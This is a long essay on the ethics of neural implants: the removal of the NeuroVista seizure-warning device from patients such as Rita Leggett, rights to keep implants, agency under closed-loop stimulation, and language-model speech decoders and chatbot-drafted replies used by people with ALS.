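### Why one device had opposite effects

The accuracy of the warnings doesn't explain the difference. Hannah Galvin, an Australian who has spoken publicly about the trial, is probably Patient 3, since her story matches closely. She had her first major seizure at 16, told friends to make a joke of it if it happened again, and joined the trial at 22. In Gulf News' *From 'magical' to 'rip it out'*, she describes an alarm that went off almost constantly, but it was accurate. Kenneally reports that Galvin was having as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, some in her sleep, and that neither she nor her doctors had known.

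Patient 6 could act on her warnings. When the light came on, she took an anti-seizure drug, which had time to work, and the seizure didn't come. Galvin couldn't do the same, because nobody can take a drug a hundred times a day. Her alarm was on nearly all the time, so it gave her nothing to decide, and all she learned from it was that she was much sicker than she had thought. Patient 6 also turned off the beep because she found it too loud, which suggests that she had some say in how the device fitted into her life.

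Gilbert and colleagues put more weight on how patients saw their illness beforehand. Patient 3 did not think of herself as epileptic, so every alert conflicted with how she saw herself. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the mild reactions of Patients 2, 4 and 5, who all called epilepsy part of them. But Gilbert's study of DBS found estrangement only among patients who saw their disease as an intrusion, and Patient 6, who was the most hostile to her epilepsy, gained the most from the implant. Together, the two studies support only the loose claim that earlier attitudes matter.

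Two other explanations also fail to distinguish the women. Patient 3 had a history of depression, but so did Patient 6. Gilbert and colleagues cite research by Wilson and others that links larger changes in self-image to seizures that start before or during adolescence, but both women were young when theirs started. With six patients and only two strong reactions, many explanations could fit the result, though it is at least obvious how the usefulness of the warnings could affect a patient's reaction.

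Gilbert and colleagues suggest that researchers may refuse to implant such devices in people whose illness already troubles their self-image. They argue that those people would lose little, because an experimental trial is not a treatment. This policy would have protected Patient 3, but it might also have kept out Patient 6, whose classmates bullied her for her seizures and who grew up wanting to hide. Paying attention to patients during a trial would be a more precise safeguard. Galvin complained about the device but felt that nobody at NeuroVista took her seriously. When a journalist asked how she felt about joining the trial, she said her life was fine, but she later told Kenneally, "I was too young to tell the truth."

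### Patient 6 and Rita Leggett

The press has also named Rita Leggett as a participant in the trial, and she is Patient 6. Kenneally writes that Leggett was the sixth and last person Gilbert reached, and quotes her telling him, in nearly the same words as Patient 6, that she had found herself with the device. She is also the "patient R" of a later case report, since Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* identifies her as its subject. Writers who cite Patient 6, patient R and Rita Leggett as separate examples are counting the same woman three times.

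Leggett was 49 when she had the operation in November 2010. She had had epilepsy since early childhood, apart from a few years in her teens, and as an adult she had a seizure about once a week. During one, she fell down some stairs and broke her jaw so badly that surgeons rebuilt it with a piece of her rib. She also lost some of her memories to seizures, and she told Kenneally that before the implant she had never had a self she could trust.

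Gilbert first spoke to her in 2015, two years after surgeons removed the device. When she said that it had become her, she was describing something she had lost and badly missed. Grief may have made the bond seem closer than it had felt at the time, or she may have noticed how close it was only when it ended. Nobody interviewed her about it while she had the implant, so there is no way to tell.

By 2013, NeuroVista had spent 70 million dollars and could not find more investors. If the battery ran out, a wire broke or the wound became infected, nobody would be there to help. The doctors let Leggett keep the implant for as long as they could. Her husband asked whether he could do anything to stop the removal, and the couple considered a second mortgage. They tried to buy the device, but *The Trauma of Losing Your Own Identity Again* (Tubig and Gilbert, 2023) reports that they were refused partly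 because no one could have maintained it. In the end she agreed to have it removed.

Leggett appears not to have sued to keep the implant, though some retellings say she did. Kenneally, Tubig and Gilbert, and Vooijs and colleagues all describe her efforts to keep it, and none of them mentions a lawsuit. Kenneally writes that Leggett was grateful for the sympathy the people involved had shown her. But she also felt abandoned. Tubig and Gilbert retell an account by the journalist Liam Drew in which Leggett went to hand back the unit, hoping for a last conversation with the trial coordinator, and met a stranger who said she could leave a note.

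### Life after removal

The case report, *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023), draws on interviews with Leggett over six years. After the device was implanted, she reported being able to do more and feeling a greater sense of continuity. After it was surgically removed, she reported lasting trauma, which Gilbert, Ienca and Cook link to a break in her agency. They write that the removal "robbed" her of the abilities the device had created, and they believe this is the first reported case of its kind.

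Kenneally's account is more mixed. Leggett wept when Kenneally asked about the device, six years after losing it. But its warnings had taught her what an approaching seizure felt like. She now takes a drug when she gets a certain "flip-floppy" feeling, sometimes after asking her husband's opinion, and she no longer has seizures. She had also chosen to put the unit aside on her wedding day, because it didn't go with the dress and she felt she would be all right. She told Kenneally that what she had gained was valuable and that she would love another implant.

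So she kept some of what the implant had given her after it was removed. She lost the certainty, and had to replace it with a skill that she doesn't always trust. That is still a real loss, and she grieved for years, but "robbed" wrongly suggests that she went back to where she had started.

Removal was good for Galvin, who was enormously relieved. In their chapter, Tubig and Gilbert also quote a man with quadriplegia whose BCI sent signals from his brain to his muscles, which let him move his right arm and hand a little. He said that losing the device would have been almost as traumatic as injuring his spinal cord again if he had believed it was permanent. The phrase in the chapter's title comes from him, but he was answering a question about why other patients refuse removal, and the interviewer had just called their loss "clearly a psychological harm". He had known from the start that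 his device was temporary. His remarks help to explain why removal might hurt, but they are weak evidence that it harmed him.

Tubig and Gilbert do not name the man, but the details fit Ian Burkhart, an American who told Gulf News that he looked forward to getting another implant and would prefer a permanent one.

Doctors rarely remove implants for reasons like NeuroVista's. Vooijs and colleagues reviewed 100 publications that bear on removal, two-thirds of them about DBS. Of the 100, 83 reported removal because of medical complications, most often infection, and only seven discussed identity. Removal can also be physically dangerous. A few people with Parkinson's disease nearly died when they lost their stimulators, because their symptoms returned so violently. Vooijs and colleagues add that most of the studies reported what medical staff thought, and few asked the users. The studies that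 described psychological harm after removal had mostly not assessed patients properly before implantation, so it is hard to say how much of the distress was new.

### The case for a right to keep the device

Surgeons need consent to operate, and according to Vooijs and colleagues, Gilbert and others argued in 2022 that agreeing to an implant does not mean agreeing to its removal. On this view, a patient who accepted the risk of infection at the beginning can still refuse to have the device removed if an infection develops.

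Gilbert, Ienca and Cook go further. They argue that the implantation may have created a new legal person, in symbiosis with the device, and that doctors must therefore ask for consent twice, once from the person before the operation and again from the "symbiotic person" after it. This seems too strong. If the woman who woke up was legally somebody else, it is unclear why she still owned Leggett's belongings or was the mother of Leggett's children. Asking for consent again doesn't require a new person, either. Leggett was one woman whose situation had changed, and people can refuse an operation they once expected to accept.

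In *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, Cassinadri and Ienca (2024) consider the removal of Leggett's implant under theories that let the mind extend beyond the brain and theories that confine it to the brain. They argue that if the implant was part of the system with which she thought, removing it altered her mind. They conclude that the removal may have violated her neurorights, which are proposed human rights that protect the brain and mind. Ienca and Roberto Andorno had suggested four of these, as *Consent in flux* (2026) explains. Cognitive liberty protects free decisions about one's own brain activity, and mental privacy protects brain data. Mental integrity protects against changes to one's mental states without consent, and psychological continuity protects the sense of being the same self over time. Cassinadri and Ienca think the removal breached the last two.

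Tesink and colleagues (2024) argue in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* that if the extended mind thesis is true, the right to mental integrity would protect the implant itself as part of the person's mind. Clark and Chalmers's argument for the thesis also covers Otto's notebook, so stealing the notebook would violate the same human right. Some philosophers would accept this, but a legislature might not.

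The case does not have to depend on where the mind ends. Leggett slept better and worried less with the implant, and those changes happened inside her head on any theory. Tubig and Gilbert argue roughly this way. Ethicists treat a possible change of identity as a serious reason for caution before implanting a device, so they should take it just as seriously before removing one. Even if removal only returns patients to their natural state, Tubig and Gilbert argue, the change matters according to how badly it disrupts the person's life. They do not claim that patients may always keep a device, but they want researchers to treat some removals as impermissible, to give weight to how long the patient has lived with the device and to any history of depression, and to offer counselling afterwards, which Leggett did not receive.

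### Objections

The most direct objection is that participants in a trial know it will end. *Consent in flux* answers that a person who agrees to removal beforehand can't know what it will mean after years of living with the device. This seems partly right, since Leggett could hardly have foreseen that she would grieve for a seizure monitor. But people are rightly held to many decisions whose consequences they couldn't foresee, and the man with quadriplegia had found it useful to know from the start that his device was temporary. Asking patients again at the end seems a fair compromise, provided they can realistically say no.

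Leggett consented to the removal, and no surgeon forced her. But if she had refused, she would have been left with wires on her brain, a battery that would eventually fail, and nobody to treat the complications. A right to refuse removal would have helped her very little without a company or hospital to keep maintaining the implant. In their summary of the paper, Cassinadri and Ienca argue that sponsors and investigators have a moral duty to keep such devices working.

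Such a duty is expensive. Vooijs and colleagues describe a disagreement between Sierra-Mercado and others, who worry that lifelong support could make some trials impossible to run, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that researchers must provide continued access to participants who benefit. Both can be right, because a duty that prevents a trial protects none of the people who might have benefited from it. A bankrupt company also cannot meet its obligations, so to help Leggett, the duty would have had to apply before NeuroVista ran out of money, for example by requiring it to set aside funds when the trial began.

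Safety can also count against keeping a device. Kenneally describes a woman who became suicidal after receiving DBS in a depression trial. Her doctors wanted to remove the implant, but she refused because she thought she had not yet had the chance to benefit from it. They told her she was not competent to decide. She wrote long, lucid emails to Gilbert, who thought that removing it would arguably violate her human rights. Her doctors could reply that the device might be making her suicidal. A right to keep an implant has to cover her as well as Leggett, and her case is much harder.

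The evidence for lasting harm from the loss of an advisory implant comes mainly from Leggett's case. Gilbert took part in both studies of her. His co-authors included Mark Cook, an investigator in the trial, and, on the earlier paper, Terry O'Brien, Leggett's neurologist. Their involvement may have made the papers gentler on the trial than an outsider would have been, although the papers were still quite critical. One well-documented case is enough to show that such harm can happen and that trials should plan for it, but not how common the harm is or whether it justifies a new human right.

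The lawyer Christoph Bublitz doubts that new rights are necessary. *Consent in flux* reports his argument that existing rights can deal with many of the concerns behind neurorights. Leggett's case gives him some support. Consent law already protected her from unwanted surgery, and her remaining problem was that nobody had to maintain the device. A right to mental integrity would help only if courts read it as requiring somebody to pay for maintenance.

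### Law and guidance in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, Cassinadri and Ienca complained of a regulatory gap over what sponsors and investigators owe people with implants after a trial ends. That gap was still mostly unfilled at the end of 2025. Vooijs and colleagues reviewed 100 publications and found two that discussed legal reasons for or against removing an implant. They also describe the law as unclear on what should happen when a manufacturer recalls a device that is risky to remove.

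Lawmakers have paid more attention to brain data than to the removal of implants. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024. UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. *Neurorights* (2026) compares proposals for legal reform in the global south, with Brazil as its main case. In Europe, *Brain Computer Interfaces (BCIs) Recommendations to the European Commission* (2026) urges the Commission to take a precautionary approach when it revises its medical device rules, and discusses a concept of "identity integrity". A patient could not rely on any of these proposals in court.

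Ownership is also unsettled. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (2025) asks whether manufacturers should keep their intellectual property rights over a device and its software once the device has become part of someone's body. The answer might matter less for patients like Leggett. Tubig and Gilbert point out that physically removing an implant requires the patient's cooperation, but a company can stop supporting it without that cooperation.

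## Who is acting when a device adjusts or decodes by itself?

Rita Leggett and Hannah Galvin had the same kind of implant, and each decided what to do when it warned her. A closed-loop stimulator instead changes the current by itself, perhaps before the patient has felt anything. This is mostly a convenience for a tremor, but sadness is different because people usually regard their feelings as their own responses, which they can give in to, resist or think over.

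In 2017, Sara Goering, Eran Klein, Darin Dougherty and Alik Widge considered devices that would regulate mood in people with depression or OCD. They worried that a device that adjusts itself might leave people with no part in regulating their own moods, where conscious control, or at least the appearance of it, is a hallmark of agency.

Some people with older devices were already confused about this. Dasgupta, Schönau and colleagues (2021), in *Does Closed-Loop DBS for Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders Raise Salient Authenticity Concerns?*, quote a patient whose stimulator did not respond to what the patient was feeling. The patient tried to separate the person they used to be, the depression, and the depression with the device added, but gave up: "it blurs to the point where I'm not sure, frankly, who I am".

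### The funeral

Suppose a woman has a closed-loop stimulator for severe depression, and her brother dies. The software has learned which patterns of brain activity went with her worst weeks. At the funeral the electrodes detect a similar pattern, and the device raises the current. Within minutes she feels lighter, and she catches herself thinking about lunch during the eulogy.

She might conclude that she is coping well, or that she loved her brother less than she thought. If she remembers the stimulator, she can't tell how much of the lightness is hers, and she may wonder the same about the sadness when it comes back the next day.

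An open-loop stimulator might also have dulled her grief, but it would have delivered the same current at the funeral as at breakfast, so she could have attributed any difference in how she felt to the funeral. If she felt too little in general, she could have told her clinician, and they could have discussed another setting. The closed-loop device changed the current in response to her brain activity at that moment, without anyone discussing the change.

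One could call this a simple malfunction, since the software misclassified grief as depression. Researchers who work on adaptive stimulation worry about such errors. One researcher interviewed by Muñoz and colleagues imagined the reverse case, in which a device classifies a patient's happiness at a family wedding as hypomania, a mild form of mania, and the patient feels depressed again in the middle of the party. Better signals would prevent some of these errors, but probably not all. Grief lasts for months and includes many different feelings, some of them cheerful, and it is defined largely by the fact that somebody has died, which an electrode can't record.

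Suppose the software was right that the woman's depression was returning on the day of the funeral, and the current held it off. Without the stimulation, she might not have got out of bed to go. The device would have done her good, but she still couldn't tell how much of her composure was her own. A more accurate device would do less harm, but it would leave her with the same uncertainty.

Closing the loop also has advantages for the sense of self. An adaptive stimulator is supposed to deliver current only when it detects a problem, so the woman might spend more of her ordinary days without stimulation than an open-loop patient does. Dasgupta and colleagues add that the recordings could help clinicians find settings that make a patient feel less alienated, without waiting for the patient to put the feeling into words at an appointment. This would have helped some of the DBS patients who felt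 estranged for weeks before anyone adjusted their settings.

It is less clear what the woman has agreed to. She consented to treatment for depression, but probably nobody asked her about funerals. Another researcher in Muñoz's study wondered whether anyone can consent to automatic moment-to-moment changes, because each one is almost like a new treatment. Of the 23 researchers, 13 brought up patients' autonomy or control over the stimulation, while only seven brought up personality and identity. People who work on these devices apparently worry more about who controls them than about whether the devices change who the patient is.

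### Depending on a device

Goering and her co-authors start from relational agency, the view that people build and sustain their capacity to act with the help of others. They suggest that a neural device could also provide this help, so they don't conclude that a closed-loop device must undermine the person who has it. On this view, the woman would have needed help to get through the funeral anyway. If a friend had held her arm or made her laugh in the car, nobody would say that the friend had taken away her agency or that her laughter wasn't hers.

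The comparison is good, but it also shows what the device lacks. The friend knows it is a funeral and would probably not try to cheer the woman up during the eulogy. The woman can also see what the friend is doing and ask her to stop, but she has nothing to respond to when a stimulator changes the current without any sign.

According to *Identifying Relational Applications of Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment Resistant Depression* (2024), some philosophers make the stronger claim that closed-loop stimulation does not threaten autonomy, because autonomy is relational to begin with. This doesn't follow. Everyone depends on somebody, but depending on a good friend is different from depending on a controlling husband. On a relational view, we should look at how the device and the person affect each other, and we could still find that the device is bad for her.

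Timothy Brown, a philosopher who worked with Goering, has studied that relationship most closely. In *Modulating Agency* (2019), he objects to describing DBS as an outside force that either gives people agency or takes it away. Much of the time, people have to work with their stimulators. Patients with movement disorders trade one symptom for another, and patients with psychiatric disorders try to work out whether an impulse is theirs or a side effect. Brown proposes that patients can get better at this, and calls the skill an "agential competence". The term seems to fit Leggett, who learned from her implant what an approaching seizure felt like, and it fits the patient who knew she wasn't herself because her stimulation had gone up that day.

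An invented patient in *Personal Responsibility in the Age of User-Controlled Neuroprosthetics* (Brown, Moore and colleagues, 2016) shows what working with a stimulator might involve. Janet Parsons is a 64-year-old financial adviser with Parkinson's disease, whose speech suffers when her stimulator is active. Her tremor starts halfway through an important presentation. An automatic device would detect the tremor and stimulate, which would steady her hands but slur her words. Only Parsons knows that, at this moment, she would rather shake and speak clearly. Brown and colleagues therefore prefer a device that works automatically until she overrules it with a command that it reads from her brain activity.

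The same design would let the woman at the funeral switch off the extra current, if she knew about it. But depression can itself change what a person wants, and a pleasant current might be hard to refuse. One of Muñoz's researchers thought it wise that patients could turn their device on or off but not adjust it, because stimulating the brain's reward system could lead to abuse.

We can also take the word "relationship" too seriously. *Deep brain stimulation and relational agency* (2020), a reply to Brown, accepts Brown's view that the stimulator is less than a fellow agent but more than a prop. It asks for more thought about what a relationship with such a thing could be, and about how the patient's relations with other people affect it. Those other relations seem important in practice. In a study by Klein and others, one patient complained that whenever they felt unwell, their family told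 them to go and flip a switch. A family that thinks like this has stopped treating a bad mood as something the patient might have a reason for, even without a closed-loop device.

### Two objections to the worry

Critics of Goering's paper have replied that illness already impairs agency. A severely depressed person may be unable to answer the phone, let alone calmly review her feelings and choose which to act on. If she already lacks that control, a device can't take it from her, and it may be the only thing that can restore it. Dasgupta and colleagues, who share some of Goering's concerns, also point out that psychiatric illness often makes people feel less like themselves and that many seek DBS to feel like themselves again.

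This reply is strong for the weeks when she is very ill. It is weaker for the funeral, where she might have grieved as healthy people do, and weaker still if the treatment works, because a device that runs for years will then spend much of that time in someone who has recovered. As she gets better, more of her feelings are ordinary ones that the device has to leave alone.

The other objection is that the worry puts too much of the self in the brain. In *Neuroessentialism in discussions about the impact of closed loop technologies*, Racine, Quintal and Sample (2017) argue that Goering and her co-authors mix accounts of identity that give the brain very different amounts of weight, and so wrongly conclude that closed-loop devices outside the nervous system raise no significant issues for identity and agency. Their counterexample is the artificial pancreas, which monitors a diabetic person's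 blood sugar and delivers insulin automatically. If agency is relational, a device that takes over a task someone has managed every day since childhood could change how that person lives and sees themselves, even though it has no contact with the brain.

Racine and colleagues are probably right about this, but their point extends the worry to more devices without removing it for those that adjust mood. Blood sugar also differs from mood. It affects how people feel, but it isn't a response to what they care about in the way that grief for a brother is.

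### If the device is part of the person, has anyone interfered?

All of this concerns how things seem to the patient, which can be misleading. In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) stress that a device may give a person with Parkinson's disease more agency, meaning more power to act, even as she feels alienated from the device and her sense of agency shrinks. They ask what the device really is in relation to its user, and the answer matters because of the rights that are meant to protect the mind.

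Normally only a moral agent, someone who can act according to moral rules, can violate a right. Lightning can set off a seizure, but it doesn't violate anyone's rights. People also don't usually violate their own rights, for instance by dwelling on a painful memory. When a doctor changes the setting of an open-loop stimulator without consent, the doctor is clearly responsible. But when a closed-loop device raises the current at a funeral, no doctor is involved at that moment. Tesink and colleagues consider whether the device itself could then be violating the patient's rights. Some philosophers would accept this, because they count any autonomous, interactive and adaptive system as a moral agent if its actions have moral consequences. Others require consciousness, or at least the ability to reason about morality.

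Tesink and colleagues argue that if the device counts as a moral agent, it could violate the patient's rights only while it remains sufficiently separate from her. If the two have merged into one agent, anything the device does to her is in effect something she does to herself.

This result is uncomfortable because a company could escape blame by making a device that people grow attached to. When Leggett said that her implant had become her, philosophers took this as a reason to protect it, but here the same closeness would remove a protection. The solution is probably to look past the device to the people and institutions that designed it. Brown argues that the way it records brain signals, classifies them and triggers stimulation reflects its designers' assumptions and biases. Somebody decided which brain activity would count as depression and how high the current could go. Those people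 remain separate from the patient however attached she becomes to the device, and today's devices are simple enough to trace back to them.

### What patients with closed-loop devices report

There is little evidence from patients about any of this. Klein and colleagues (2016) asked 15 people who had received DBS for depression or OCD what they would think of a device that adjusted itself. The patients wanted to know how much control they would keep, and were concerned about being their authentic selves. Their experience of DBS makes their opinions worth having, but none of them had used a self-adjusting device.

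People with epilepsy have used the RNS System, the first closed-loop brain stimulator on the market. For *Closed-Loop Neuromodulation and Self-Perception in Clinical Treatment of Refractory Epilepsy*, Haeusermann, Lechner and colleagues (2023) sat in on clinic visits at one American medical centre and interviewed 12 patients and their caregivers. The patients generally did not think that the implant or its stimulation had changed their personality or how they saw themselves. A study of 12 patients at one hospital could easily miss a rare effect, but ethicists had predicted more than a rare effect, so the finding counts against their prediction.

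The implant did change how patients thought about their illness. It stores recordings that patients and doctors could look at together and describe in the same words. Haeusermann and colleagues call this a new way of understanding epilepsy. A drawback is that the recordings can contradict the patient. Someone who reports a good month may have to dispute a chart that shows otherwise, and the doctor may believe the chart. Galvin experienced something like this when her implant revealed how ill she was.

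The best test so far of whether Parkinson's patients want automatic adjustment is a small study from Berlin. Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, switched eight patients from constant to adaptive stimulation and had them fill in questionnaires at home for about two weeks on each kind. Average well-being rose from 5.9 to 6.7 points, and six of the eight chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. The patients knew which kind they were getting, so hope may explain part of the improvement. Their choice to stay is a little more convincing, because six patients were still on adaptive stimulation more than four months later.

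Of the two who went back, one had only minor complaints to begin with and found the extra programming visits too much trouble. The other had persistent trouble walking, which adaptive stimulation did not improve, although well-being and movement improved on the questionnaires. That patient decided walking mattered more, and the team switched the stimulation back. Both patients could leave the automatic loop when they wanted to, but a patient can do this only if someone at the clinic is willing to help.

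The automatic adjustment also needed a lot of human work. Patients attended almost eight programming visits on average, and one attended 13. At the first follow-up visit, the current had been stuck at its upper or lower limit in 6 of the 16 brain hemispheres, so the device had barely adapted there. When it did adapt, the current typically varied within a range of about 0.6 milliamps that the clinicians had chosen.

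The most worrying fault was a feedback loop. Movement can disturb the recording in a way that looks like beta activity, so the device raises the current. Too much current can cause involuntary writhing movements, which disturb the recording further. In one patient, walking was enough to raise the reading and the current. Busch and colleagues found the cause by watching the signal on a screen while the patient walked. They corrected it by lowering the upper limit, lengthening the delay and taking the signal from the less affected side.

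These results may not carry over to mood. Sadness is often a reaction that the person has a reason for, and a device that suppresses it could remove that reaction. Seizures and tremors are not responses to anything, so suppressing them does not carry this risk. Patients and clinicians can also check a movement device by looking. If the woman at the funeral had been caught in a vicious circle like the one in Berlin, there would have been no writhing for anyone to see, and the mood she relied on to notice the problem would have been part of it.

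Depression also has no marker as reliable as beta activity is in Parkinson's disease. Dasgupta and colleagues mention that depression may be a collection of several conditions, in which case a marker that works for one patient may fail for another.

Movement and mood are not entirely separate, though. Some Parkinson's patients developed mania or a short temper under constant stimulation, and adaptive stimulation may not prevent this. Busch's team studied symptoms and programming, not whether patients felt that they were the ones acting. The Berlin results show that most of these patients preferred the device and trusted it enough to keep it, but not what it would be like to have a device follow one's feelings all day.

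### Casey Harrell's sentences

A stimulator may change what someone feels or wants, whereas a decoder interprets what the person is trying to do and may get it wrong. Many decoders now contain language models, which fill gaps in the brain signal with likely words.

Casey Harrell, an American climate campaigner with ALS, has used such a decoder more than anybody else. In 2023, surgeons placed 256 tiny electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that over almost two years he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours without a researcher present, and communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. Before that, he communicated about seven words a minute through people who had learned to understand his speech. In *Living life through a brain-computer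 interface* (Harrell and Card), he writes that what really gutted him about losing his speech was waking up one day unable to sing to his two-year-old daughter.

When Harrell tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting. The estimates are uncertain, so a language model turns them into the most likely sequences of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. When he finishes, a larger language model scores the candidate sentences again. About a year after the operation, this model also began taking into account what he had said recently. The same brain activity could therefore produce different sentences in conversations about work and about dinner.

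Speech decoders normally use this kind of prediction. The neurosurgeon Edward Chang, whose team built a different decoder, compares it in BrainFacts' *How This AI-Powered System Aims to Cut Communication Lags* to the prediction on a smartphone keyboard, which relies on the "statistics of English". An implant records only a fraction of the brain's activity, and the recording is noisy, so the output would be much less readable without these statistics.

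How closely the output matches what Harrell meant depends on the situation. In one kind of test, he tried to say sentences shown on a screen, so the researchers knew the right answer. More than 99% of the words were correct when he made sounds, and 96.5% when he only moved his face, which was faster and, he found, less tiring. In daily life only Harrell knew the right answer, so he rated each sentence himself. He rated 53% as completely correct, corrected another 13%, and accepted 26% as mostly correct. The remaining 8% or so were wrong.

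A listener would often be unable to tell which were which, because the language model produces words that go together whether or not they are his. One sentence that Harrell marked as mostly correct was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A decoding error that would probably be obvious without a language model can instead look like a strange remark by Harrell, and the people who talk to him have to allow for that.

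Correcting a sentence takes effort, and the software also shapes the corrections. At first Harrell chose from the five most likely sentences. Later he could replace single words, either by picking from a list that software suggested based on the context or by typing on a screen keyboard. In the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, he told Card's team that he could get a sentence completely right about 30 to 40% of the time. He thought that most of the totally wrong ones were very short and came from his obsession with finding the exact right word. The model works better with more context, so it helps least when he wants a word that is hard to predict from the rest of the sentence. Presumably, somebody who cared less about the exact word would accept more of the model's choices.

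Even so, these are Harrell's sentences in every way that usually matters. He decides to speak, chooses what to say and attempts each word. He sees the text and can correct it before software reads it aloud in a voice modelled on his old one. The language model's role is like that of the interpreters who used to repeat his words for strangers. They must have guessed at times too, and nobody thought they were the ones talking. He can now joke and argue about Wordle with his family, who seem to have no doubt that he is the one speaking.

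When the decoded text is wrong and Harrell lets it pass, he is still responsible for sending it, much like someone who sends an email without proofreading it. But he didn't choose the wrong words, and it would be unfair to hold him to them. He sometimes turns off the rating step, usually for physical comfort and sometimes because he has to speak quickly in an emergency. A court or employer that wanted to quote him would need to know whether he had checked the sentence.

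### The cursor and the feeling of control

Harrell uses the same electrodes to move a computer cursor. Card's team first told him to imagine moving a mouse with his hand. Over time he stopped thinking about movement and relied on what he called "intuition". This resembles what happens when people learn to drive or type, and it suggests that an action can feel more like a person's own as they pay less attention to producing it.

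The software also quietly improves some of his actions. He presses buttons on one of his screens by looking at them, and the software pulls his gaze marker towards the middle of any nearby button, so he presses buttons he would otherwise have missed. It would be pedantic to say that the software pressed them, since he was aiming for them.

In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale, Schurger and Blanke (2015) tested how such help affects the feeling of control. Volunteers controlled an action on a screen with their brain activity, and the researchers made the screen differ from what the decoder had read. People generally felt less in control when the two differed. But when the change corrected an action they were controlling badly, they could feel strongly in control, sometimes more so the larger the correction. Their sense of having caused the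 action depended mainly on whether the screen showed the result they wanted.

Designers can therefore build BCIs that help users without making them feel like passengers, but asking users is not a reliable way to find out who did something. A person may sincerely claim an action that the software mostly carried out if it came out well, and disown one of their own if it came out badly. This matters less with a cursor, since people usually know which button they want. But people often find out what they want to say by saying it, so when a model offers a sentence that seems right, they may have no earlier intention to compare it with.

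### Replies that a chatbot drafts

Some implant users have chatbots write for them. Bradford Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, was the third person to receive Neuralink's implant, which he uses to move a cursor. On X, he invited people to ask him anything and used the chatbot Grok to turn his text into full answers. *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* (Tangermann) includes a reply to another user saying that Smith is typing it straight from his brain. Smith later told MIT Technology Review, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft".

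This is a sensible description, and it separates responsibility for words from writing them, which go together in ordinary conversation. A politician is responsible for a speech that someone else wrote, and readers tolerate this because they know how political speeches are written. Smith's readers thought they were reading the words of a man who had finally found a way to speak, and many would have wanted to know that Grok had written some of them.

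Another example from Smith is harder to judge. A friend asked for ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses, and Smith chose the suggestion of a bouquet of carrots. He called it creative and funny, as he might call someone else's idea. He had chosen the joke but hadn't come up with it. If the friend was amused, it was partly because he took the joke as a sign of Smith's sense of humour, which an illness like ALS makes hard to show.

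Synchron, which makes a different implant, has built such suggestions into its system. According to Slashdot's *ChatGPT Has Been Integrated Into a Brain Implant*, a patient called Mark can answer a message by choosing one of several ChatGPT replies with a single click, and can refresh the list if none is right. Mark says the replies have come to sound more like things he might say, and occasionally include a swear word, as his own remarks do. He told CNBC, in a report that NBC San Diego carried, that the feature saves him time and energy.

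Eran Klein, one of the four who raised the worry about closed loops, told MIT Technology Review that there is a trade-off between speed and accuracy when a BCI works with AI. For someone like Mark, giving up some accuracy may well be worth it. If every word takes effort, the alternative to a suggested reply may be a shorter reply or none, and friends who never got a reply would know even less about him than they would from replies written with ChatGPT's help.

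The trade is harder to judge when the suggestions are good, because a person will refresh the list less often as it improves. Mark's approval shows that the suggestions suit him, but not that he would have said the same things, and after a few years of choosing from such lists he may no longer know. Tangermann also points out that Elon Musk controls Neuralink, Grok and X, and could in principle influence Smith's answers. The article gives no evidence that he has, but Smith could hardly rule it out by checking whether the drafts felt right.

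In all these systems, the user has to do something before any words appear. Harrell has to try to speak, and Smith and Mark have to click. Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* describes a newer implant that lets people communicate by thinking the words they want to say, without attempting to say them. This is less tiring, which may determine whether somebody with late-stage ALS uses it at all. But people think many sentences they would never say, and the attempt to speak distinguishes the ones they mean for others. A decoder that reads inner speech needs some other sign that the user has decided to talk.

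## What would count as losing oneself?

When a decoder gets one of Casey Harrell's sentences wrong, he can tell, because he knows what he meant to say. People who wonder whether an implant has changed who they are have nothing so definite to check against. They and their families can each compare who the patient is now with who they remember, but they may reach different answers. Philosophers have proposed several theories of what makes people who they are. According to *Becoming more oneself*, a useful theory would distinguish changes that affect someone as a person from other changes, and help patients work out whether a change has made them more or less themselves.

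The cases of Adrian and a gambler test these theories well, because most people would judge them differently. Adrian, now open, talkative and sometimes tactless, thinks he is himself at last, but his wife disagrees. The gambler, whose case Sharp and Wasserman (2016) retell, is a 63-year-old man with Parkinson's disease. He had been so careful with money that his family called him stingy, but a month after the operation he began to gamble heavily. Nobody had warned him, because nobody yet knew of the risk. The family had to sell the house, and his wife wanted a divorce. A week after the stimulation stopped, he could sit in a café with money in his pocket and ignore the slot machine. When the stimulation resumed, he began buying scratch cards.

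Switching off the current gives good evidence of what it does, but not of which traits belong to the person. Adrian's compulsions came back when he tried other settings. If whatever disappears with the current is a side effect and whatever stays is the person, then the compulsions are the real Adrian and his freedom from them is a side effect. Hardly anyone would accept that, least of all Adrian. We need some other reason to call the gambling a side effect and Adrian's openness a recovery.

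### The story of a life

The philosopher Marya Schechtman argues that people become who they are by understanding their lives as a continuing story. Under her articulation constraint, they must be able to explain the main facts of their history and why they acted as they did. Under her reality constraint, the story must fit basic observable facts about the world. Within those limits, people can change their lives completely, for example by emigrating or converting to a religion, without losing their identity. They risk losing it when the story stops being continuous. This explains quite well why patients find sudden changes under stimulation so unsettling, since a sudden change with a mechanical cause doesn't look like anything they did.

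Schechtman imagines Mr Garrison, a shy 61-year-old Republican who has DBS for Parkinson's disease. He becomes gregarious, turns into a Democrat and gives up work he loved to campaign for good causes. If he attributes these changes to personal growth, he breaks the reality constraint, because the stimulation caused them. If he accepts that it did, he can name the cause of his new passions but can't explain them by his own plans and beliefs, so he breaks the articulation constraint. Schechtman concludes that DBS can threaten identity.

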